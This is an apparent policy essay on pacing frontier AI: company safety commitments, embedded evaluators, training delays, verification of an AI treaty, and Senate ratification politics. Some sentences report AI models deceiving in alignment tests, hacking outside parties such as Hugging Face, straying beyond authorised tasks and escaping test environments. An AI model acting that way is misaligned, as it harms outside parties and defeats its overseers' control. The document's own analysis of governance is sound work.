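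Companies have kept more of their safety reporting than of their promises to stop development. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and has committed to outside review in some cases. As Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out, California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so Anthropic could not drop its own. Because of these laws, published frameworks are a poor measure of whether companies still follow each other voluntarily.

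### Employees, evaluators and the White House Accord

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of rival frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and describes it as preparation for future coordination.

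The best evidence of copying comes from September 12, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman promised the same at OpenAI later that day. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of Google and xAI joined them within 24 hours in supporting a slower pace. Altman already had a reason to invite outsiders in, because OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face that summer. But the incident had been public for weeks, and he made the promise only after Anthropic did.

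Before either company had evaluators in place, Trump brought the industry together. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, carries the signatures of Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

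1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of these layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may train it. The Accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

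Anthropic was the first AI company to give METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what the public could learn, even from the company that had gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access.

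OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, was narrower than Altman's promise. It chose four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each for a particular task. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

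The Accord raised the minimum for six companies, but it may also have given OpenAI a reason to do less than its rival had done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord, which calls for an outside evaluator but not for employee-like access. A weak early treaty could likewise give a country a reason not to take a stronger step it was considering.

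### Limits that cost something

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving up the October release was real restraint, but OpenAI's own test results prompted it. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer because each had discovered that its own models had hacked outsiders.

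Basu reports that Altman also delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in delaying its listing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record.

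Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable.

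*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a competitor, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

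The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

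If the effect is proportional to the length of the delay, these estimates imply that the 60-day delay to an American training run in the earlier example would postpone dangerous capabilities by only three or four days. Such a step would therefore give away less of the lead than critics fear, but even a government determined to win could take it with little sacrifice.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Martin reports that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slower industry. But on the day of the November announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). The announcement covered much else, so the delay may not explain the rise. Still, a rival government would have found no evidence of sacrifice in the markets. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic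 had finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage anyway.

| Step | Who went first | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and 12 companies had one by the end of 2025 |
| Embedding evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same that day, then gave narrower access |
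| Postponing a stock market listing | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic listed in November |
| Delaying a training run with no incident to explain it | Anthropic, November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The 14-day wait should be a good test, over the next few months, of whether companies copy one another. No law requires it and no incident forced it, so if OpenAI or Google adopted something similar, imitation would be the most likely explanation.

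### Was this a race to the top?

Amodei uses the name "Race to the Top" for the process described earlier, in which competition for staff and customers spreads responsible practices. Amodei says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission, and believes its record supports the strategy.

The record supports part of this. Altman made his promise so soon after Anthropic's that shared incidents can't fully explain it, and OpenAI gave outsiders access when no law required it. But the practices that spread were ones a company could adopt without slowing its training. Recruits can reward a company for having evaluators, and perhaps even for a short delay. A company that stopped frontier work altogether would have less to offer many recruits, and so less influence over its competitors.

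Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. It is hard to tell which effect is larger because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. If the risk from superintelligence is as high as Mowshowitz believes, even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits of several good practices.

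Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. The second charge is hard to dismiss because Anthropic retreated from its original scaling policy. Karpf also thinks embedded evaluators will achieve little without legal force. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because governments require it. Karpf may underrate the evaluators. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least knew what was missing. But METR could not have made Anthropic stop a training run.

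Government pressure explains some of what Amodei attributes to companies following one another's example. The federal government had restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the months before the July letter, and state laws already required companies to publish safety frameworks. Three of the Accord's six signatories had also reported models that went beyond their test environments, so they had their own reasons to promise better controls.

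### From companies to countries

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Yet they hire from the same pool of researchers, sell to the same customers and give access to some of the same evaluators. One president could also convene their leaders. If companies with this much in common still promised to stop only under certain conditions, the United States and China will probably find it harder to follow each other's example. A company that falls behind loses revenue, while a government that falls behind may fear for its country's security.

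Restraint is in one respect easier for countries than for companies, because a country may have fewer rivals to rely on. In the assurance game, a country with one serious rival needs to be two-thirds confident that the rival will show restraint. A company with four rivals, each deciding independently, needs about 90% confidence in each to be two-thirds confident in all four. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about every company close to a highly capable model, so one careless company would release Anthropic from the promise.

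A government can overcome its own companies' reluctance to slow down alone by passing a law that binds all of them at once, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. That reluctance is therefore a reason for Washington to regulate the companies together, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would match an American halt. It does suggest, as the Chinese companies' pledges do, that China could adopt American procedures long before it accepted a limit.

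## Whether domestic monitoring makes a treaty easier to verify

A government that limits AI development has to check that its companies obey. Some supporters of halting first count this as a benefit, because the checks would show other countries that a treaty could work. Harack and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether governments will sign an AI agreement can depend on whether they can verify it. A working American system would show that inspectors can police AI companies, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can police the American government, which is what China would need to know.

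### Counting chips and data centres

A register of chips and data centres shows how much computing power a country has and where it is. The United States has only begun to collect similar data. On November 27 the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would start in 2027 and measure energy use. Federal regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to register customers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

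One megawatt powers roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, so the survey would miss many sites the treaty would cover.

Other American rules apply to chips abroad. The restrictions that took effect on November 19 require licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, would require exporters to secure chips against smuggling. But Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that site audits are only one of several options, and that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit.

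A foreign inspector would need to count the chips and then find out whether any were missing from the register. Counting is fairly easy. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. Satellites can usually spot a cluster of that size by its cooling equipment, unless someone has disguised it, but a cluster of 1,000 chips can use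 the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

### Checking what the chips did

A report on a large training run shows what a developer claims to have done. China has more experience with such reporting than the United States, where developers voluntarily submit their strongest models for federal review. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing that regulators have built over four years without dramatically slowing innovation.

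An inspector could compare such reports with the number of chips. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 60 days, or 6 million chip-days. If the company reports 3.5 million for training and 2 million for serving customers, half a million are unexplained, enough to run 10,000 chips for 50 days. The comparison can reveal a gap, but a company could still hide training by reporting it as customer use.

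Inspectors inside the company could look for that. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators, though with less freedom than an arms inspector would want. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in an earlier risk assessment, METR had to justify each question in advance and could not ask companies to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss everything they had received.

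AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much wider access, called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors would work beside employees and read the company's messages, code and records of computer use. A government could introduce this at home and then let a rival's inspectors in if the rival did the same. The foreign inspectors would also need a right of entry that the host could not easily withdraw, and a way to search for work outside the companies on the list.

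Records of what a company trained would let inspectors check work that finished before they arrived. Inspectors would need evidence that nobody had altered the records, and a rival may not trust the chips that produced them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. An inspector could also rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, whose author builds such tools, lists things a rival might want to confirm, such as whether a developer used the agreed code and data.

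These methods are less mature than counting chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 review, found no prototype good enough to prove that a cluster was only serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as ready for use, but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

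### Whose inspectors?

A government can trust its own inspectors because it chose them, can punish them for lying and wants to know what its companies are doing. A rival has to consider that the government itself may be cheating, with the inspectors' help.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States is fully complying with its own halt, a 20% chance that a company is cheating on its own and a 20% chance that Washington is running a secret project. American inspectors catch 90% of cheating companies but never report a government project. If they find nothing, Beijing's estimate of full compliance rises from 60% to 73%, which is above the two thirds that a follower with the assurance payoffs needs. But if all of Beijing's doubts were about a government project, a clean report would leave its estimate at 60%.

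Governments can also cheat in ways that companies can't. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies should be enough to enforce domestic rules, since a company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own data centres. A state might do that, or interfere with the equipment before delivery. The project therefore wants stronger hardware checks for an international agreement. It also expects the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than Washington would have choosing them alone.

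*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspection bodies would probably have to be international, partly because national ones might be lenient with their own side. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose paper is an overview of other people's proposals, don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the step that matters most to a rival.

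### Why countries refuse inspections they could pass

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries usually fail to agree on inspections that could save them the cost of an arms race, because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. In the paper's model, one state could arm secretly and the other monitors it. A deal is possible only if the monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it and doesn't give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

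A simplified version of their formula shows how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Suppose a secret effort lowers the cheater's payoff by 0.1 points per period and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 12 points more than being caught, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 12 − 0.1 = 1.1. Keeping the deal is worth 2 points more than losing it, and the cheater loses the deal if the effort succeeds or if inspectors detect it. If they detect an unfinished effort with probability *m*, the expected loss is 2 × (0.1 + 0.9*m*), which equals the expected gain when *m* is 50%. If success is worth 20 points instead of 12, *m* has to be about 94%.

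Now suppose that any inspection that catches more than 60% of secret efforts would reveal so much that the monitoring state would prefer to attack. A deal is possible when the prize is 12, because inspections that catch 50% to 60% of secret efforts satisfy both sides, but no level of inspection does when the prize is 20. Superintelligence would be a very large prize, so a treaty to prevent it would need intrusive inspections.

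Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships because spies could count them without inspections. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses.

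Chinese inspectors would run into the same problem at an American data centre that trains models, serves businesses and does some work for the Pentagon.

| What the inspector does | What it helps to confirm | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the chips | The register is accurate | How much damage an attack on the site would do |
| Measures power and network traffic | No large training run is under way | Which cables and cooling systems to sabotage |
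| Reads the records of computer use | The company reported its work honestly | Training methods and military customers |
| Reruns some of the work | The records are genuine | Code and possibly data |

AI Frontiers argues that inspections would sacrifice little secrecy, since spies and hackers can already steal most of what inspectors would see. That may be true of training methods, but it is less convincing for the layout of a site, especially since AI Frontiers also argues that either country could respond to refused inspections by disrupting the other's training with cyberattacks.

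A halt could make some inspections less intrusive, because an inspector can use a power meter to confirm that a switched-off cluster is idle, without reading any code. This is probably the best reason to think that halting first would help with verification. But a halt on development would leave most data centres running to serve customers, and inspectors would still have to distinguish that work from training.

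An American demonstration would also prove less about inspections in China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a closed state more than an open one, particularly where the sites belong to the government or contain military secrets. The Chinese government could accept that inspections work in the United States and still refuse to allow them in China.

### The seismometers of 1986

The Soviet Union once let foreigners demonstrate nuclear test monitoring before any treaty required it. On May 28, 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*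 (1986). By mid-July, American scientists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported.

The first year would cost NRDC an estimated $2.4 million. NRDC planned to place permanent instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where it expected them to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons. The scientists later tested the network with chemical explosions of known size, and one station recorded a ten-ton blast from 255 kilometres away. Experts still disagreed about whether such results would hold across the whole Soviet Union.

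The Reagan administration was less welcoming than Moscow. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of its preferred device for measuring explosions. But the project impressed Congress. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, its first vote for a binding moratorium. NRDC attributed the vote to moderates who thought the stations might reflect a change in Soviet attitudes to verification. Congress dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit.

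Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, say the project broke the deadlock in the testing talks and showed that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed limit on explosions. Both are from a Russian institute that took part, so they may overstate the project's influence. In 1988, the two governments measured explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that this helped later agreements. Those agreements limited the size of tests without ending them. The demonstrations made limits easier to check but did not make Reagan want to stop testing.

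The project supports a narrower claim than the one about domestic monitoring. It was persuasive because Americans installed the instruments on Soviet soil. Soviet scientists reporting on their own test site would hardly have been as convincing. The stations also could detect little besides explosions, and there were no Soviet tests to record during the moratorium. The closest equivalent for AI would be inviting Chinese engineers to attach their own recorder to an American cluster that had stopped training.

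### Building the checks without the halt

A country can build most of this monitoring without halting AI development. The AI Futures Project suggests that Washington could test ways of measuring how companies use their chips before enforcing any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to try out verification measures, such as live video tours of data centres, for later agreements. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China through the two countries' existing dialogue. These steps would all preserve the leading country's bargaining position. A halt would test the monitoring more realistically, because companies have little reason to evade a limit that nobody enforces.

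Domestic monitoring could also help a rival. It could use a public register to choose sites to attack, and a published account of what inspectors missed to learn how to hide its own work. If American inspectors caught a company cheating, Beijing might conclude that the inspectors were competent, or that the limits didn't work.

A rival could also mistake the monitoring for preparation to race. A government that knows where every chip is and has inspectors in every company could use both to take control of the industry and run a national AI project. Foreign observers would make this less likely, as would rules that also bind the government. A secret domestic system would look worst to Beijing, though it would protect the most information.

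### Why the checks may not wait

The case for starting early comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper that MIRI's Peter Barnett published in August. Barnett asks how governments that later decided to restrain AI might find that they no longer could, and describes four ways this might happen:

- Chips spread to so many places that governments can't find or monitor them.
- Better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, or across many small clusters.
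- Someone trains a dangerous model, after which governments have to control its use as well as further training.
- Dependence on AI, company lobbying or conflict between great powers makes restraint politically impossible.

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability each year by a factor estimated at anywhere from 3 to 60. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. The number needed would fall to 10,000, about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, in just over two years at the slower rate and in less than seven months at the faster rate. The calculation leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would shorten both times.

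The third danger affects when to halt. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run it. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so copying them is easy, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A leader that stops before training a dangerous model can let inspectors check its large clusters, but one that stops afterwards can't prove that it has given the model up.

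Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty means the window could stay open for years. But the measures Barnett recommends are fairly modest. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips and exchanging information with China. Barnett says they do not amount to a halt, and warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Putting these measures in place before a halt would also save time afterwards, while the follower is catching up.

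## How domestic politics changes the effect of halting first

Even the modest measures that Barnett recommends need money and legal authority. A leading country that wants to halt AI development has to persuade its own legislators, companies and voters as well as its rival, and their reactions partly determine whether a halt makes a treaty easier to reach.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which national leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with the people at home who have to approve the result. Putnam calls this approval ratification, whether it takes a formal vote or just the cooperation of an agency or industry that could wreck the deal. A country's win-set is all the agreements that its domestic institutions would ratify, and two governments can make a deal only if their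 win-sets overlap.

The size of a win-set depends on what people expect to happen without an agreement: the worse they expect it to be, the more agreements they will accept. A halt by one country changes these expectations on both sides. If the United States stops while China keeps going, Americans have more reason to want a treaty and the Chinese have less, unless they are afraid of racing alone.

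Suppose a treaty would put the same limit on the United States and China, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a full halt). Before either country halts, the United States would ratify any limit from 1 to 4. China would accept any from 3 to 6, because a weaker one would bring in foreign inspectors without slowing the Americans much.

| Situation | US win-set | China's win-set | Limits both would ratify |
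|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has halted | 1–4 | 3–6 | 3–4 |
| US halts and gains support at home | 1–8 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| US halts and also reassures China | 1–8 | 3–9 | 3–8 |
| US halts and provokes a backlash | 1–2 | 3–6 | None |
| US halts and China prefers to race alone | 1–8 | None | None |

In the last row, no joint limit appeals to China, because a treaty would slow Chinese companies, let American ones restart, or both. Even when a halt makes a deal more likely, it may weaken the American negotiators. Putnam observed that the other side can win concessions from a negotiator more easily if it knows the negotiator's country would ratify almost anything.

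A small win-set can therefore be an advantage, as Schelling argued about officials who negotiate under a law they can't change. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the first row of the table, American negotiators who wanted the weakest possible limit would benefit if the Senate refused anything above 3, since China would have to accept 3. But if the Senate refused anything above 2, there would be no treaty.

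A halt written into law could instead help negotiators who want a strict treaty. If Congress let companies restart only under a joint limit of at least 5, American negotiators could honestly say they had no authority to accept 3 or 4. But if China refused to sign, the American halt would continue, so this would work only if China also wanted a treaty.

Tight domestic limits don't reliably help a negotiator. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a negotiator with tight limits at home does better against one with looser limits. If the two sides are unsure about each other's limits, the result can reverse, and delay can leave both worse off. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a smaller win-set (the range of agreements that could be ratified at home) can rule out good agreements as well as bad ones. The European Union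 is a more encouraging example. Meunier attributes its frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to its unusual institutions. But trade talks can drag on for years without much danger, while a delay that long would be dangerous for a country that has already halted its AI development.

### How a halt could gain or lose support at home

American AI companies that had to stop building better models would have a strong reason to want their Chinese competitors to stop too. Chemical companies came to support global limits on CFCs partly for this reason. Some voters might also fear a halt less after living with one, especially if opponents had predicted an economic collapse that didn't happen. Once companies had reassigned their staff and investors had moved their money, fewer people would gain by restarting.

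The companies could also spend money to get the halt lifted. Putnam expected the people with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification. A few rich companies and their investors would bear most of the cost of a halt, while everyone would share the gain in safety, so the opponents would probably be better organised than the supporters. Publicity could make compromise even harder, as it seems to have done for both governments when the Panama Canal became a popular cause.

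Passing a halt could also use up favours that the president would later need to win senators' votes for a treaty. President Carter's White House, for example, won over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaties with favours such as public works projects.

Senators might then ask what a treaty would add if the United States had already stopped. It would bind China, but it would also bring foreign inspectors into American data centres. Supporters of the 1963 test ban faced a similar question, because the superpowers had already tried an informal moratorium. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the debate, includes the reply that the moratorium had been only an exchange of intentions, which was "quite different" from a formal treaty.

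### What presidents promised in return for votes

President Kennedy had stopped atmospheric tests before he asked the Senate to approve the 1963 treaty, but he still had to promise that other weapons work would continue. Two weeks before the vote, he gave eight assurances in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963), including that the United States would carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently", stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, get better at detecting violations and maintain strong weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the military chiefs gave their support in return for aggressive underground testing and more money for the laboratories.

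Kennedy also told the Senate that the growth of the American arsenal had helped to persuade others to accept a limit. Critics of halting first could argue that an active AI programme would help in the same way, although the treaty Kennedy was defending followed his own unilateral step.

President Obama made much larger concessions at home to secure New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif, 2010) describes a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on warheads and the facilities that maintain them, and another $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. When Senator Jon Kyl, a leading Republican voice on nuclear weapons, questioned whether this was enough, the administration added $5 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support. Another Republican senator, Johnny Isakson, thanked the treaty's managers for amendments that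 protected missile defence and modernisation (Congressional Record, 2010). The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* notes that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads.

| Treaty | What the United States kept doing | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Testing underground and developing weapons | 80–19, with 14 votes to spare |
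| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Maintaining its weapons without test explosions | 48–51, 18 votes short |
| New START, 2010 | Modernising warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers | 71–26, with 6 votes to spare |

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for asking the Senate to ban something the country has already stopped doing. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, yet only 7% of the Republicans who voted on the treaty in 1999 supported it. President Clinton's bad relations with the Republican Senate, which had held his impeachment trial earlier that year, may explain part of this. But after seven years without tests, there was still no two-thirds majority for a permanent ban. Senators could also reject the treaty without restarting the tests.

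A president who had halted AI development would have less to offer the Senate than Kennedy or Obama did. The president couldn't promise better models, but could promise more chips, power stations, cyber defences and military uses of existing AI. China might object that the chips and power stations would help the United States restart quickly. Russia doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that accompanied New START, but any new missiles still had to fit within the treaty's limits. A larger stock of chips, by contrast, could be the main thing a country needed to break an AI treaty.

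### Why the Senate might distrust a president who halts first

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why some presidents have to make more concessions than others to get a treaty through the Senate. They compare New START with the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had similar terms. George W. Bush, whom senators regarded as a hawk, won unanimous approval for the Moscow Treaty with few concessions. In the paper's model, most senators can't tell whether a treaty is safe, so they judge it partly by who signed it. A hawk would sign only a safe treaty, whereas a dove, who wants to cut weapons whether or not the other country complies, might also sign an unsafe one.

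Suppose senators think there is a 60% chance that China would keep an AI treaty. If the president would sign only a treaty that China would keep, the signature raises their estimate to 100%. If the president would also sign half the treaties that China would break, their estimate rises only to 75%. If the president would sign every treaty, their estimate stays at 60%.

This model defines a dove as a leader who accepts limits before the other country does, so a president who halts AI development first counts as one. The halt may persuade Beijing that the president is sincere, but it also gives senators a reason to think the president would sign a bad treaty.

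Doves can make up for this by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject. In 1979, Carter needed such a senator for SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defence, wanted military spending to rise by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. In December Carter announced about 4%, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he withdrew the treaty. Kreps and colleagues think an endorsement won through concessions can still be good evidence that a treaty is safe, because an expert would demand much larger concessions to support an unsafe one.

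### Washington in late 2026

By the same logic, Trump could probably get an AI treaty through the Senate more easily than a president who had campaigned for a pause, because few senators would suspect him of wanting to slow down for its own sake. But he doesn't want such a treaty, and his allies object to much weaker measures. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who rejects a moratorium, said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's proposed rules for frontier AI companies "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to serve themselves. Leicht and Singer write that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop companies from agreeing to slow down together.

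Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to the publication Transformer, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the restraint supporters of a halt want, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills.

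A power to limit the pace of AI would help American negotiators even if no president used it before a treaty, because they could show Beijing that Washington was able to keep its side of a deal. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home. After trade talks in the 1960s, for example, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up. A 1974 law reassured other countries by guaranteeing that Congress would vote on the next trade deal without amending it. Congress could make the same promise about an AI agreement.

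A treaty is harder to pass than a bill because two thirds of the senators present must agree to it, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* shows. Suppose 45 senators would support only a strict AI treaty, 45 would support only a weak one and 10 would support either. Each treaty would get 55 votes, a majority but 12 short of the 67 needed if all 100 senators vote. The president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities. Nixon did this in 1972 with the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, which passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House.

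Opinion polls are a poor guide to votes on a treaty, because people can be concerned about AI without supporting a particular treaty. Just before the New START vote, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, yet 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Voters already pay much more attention to AI than they did to New START. Pollsters would learn more by asking voters whether they would still support a halt after China had kept developing AI for six months.

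### Who could block a treaty in Beijing?

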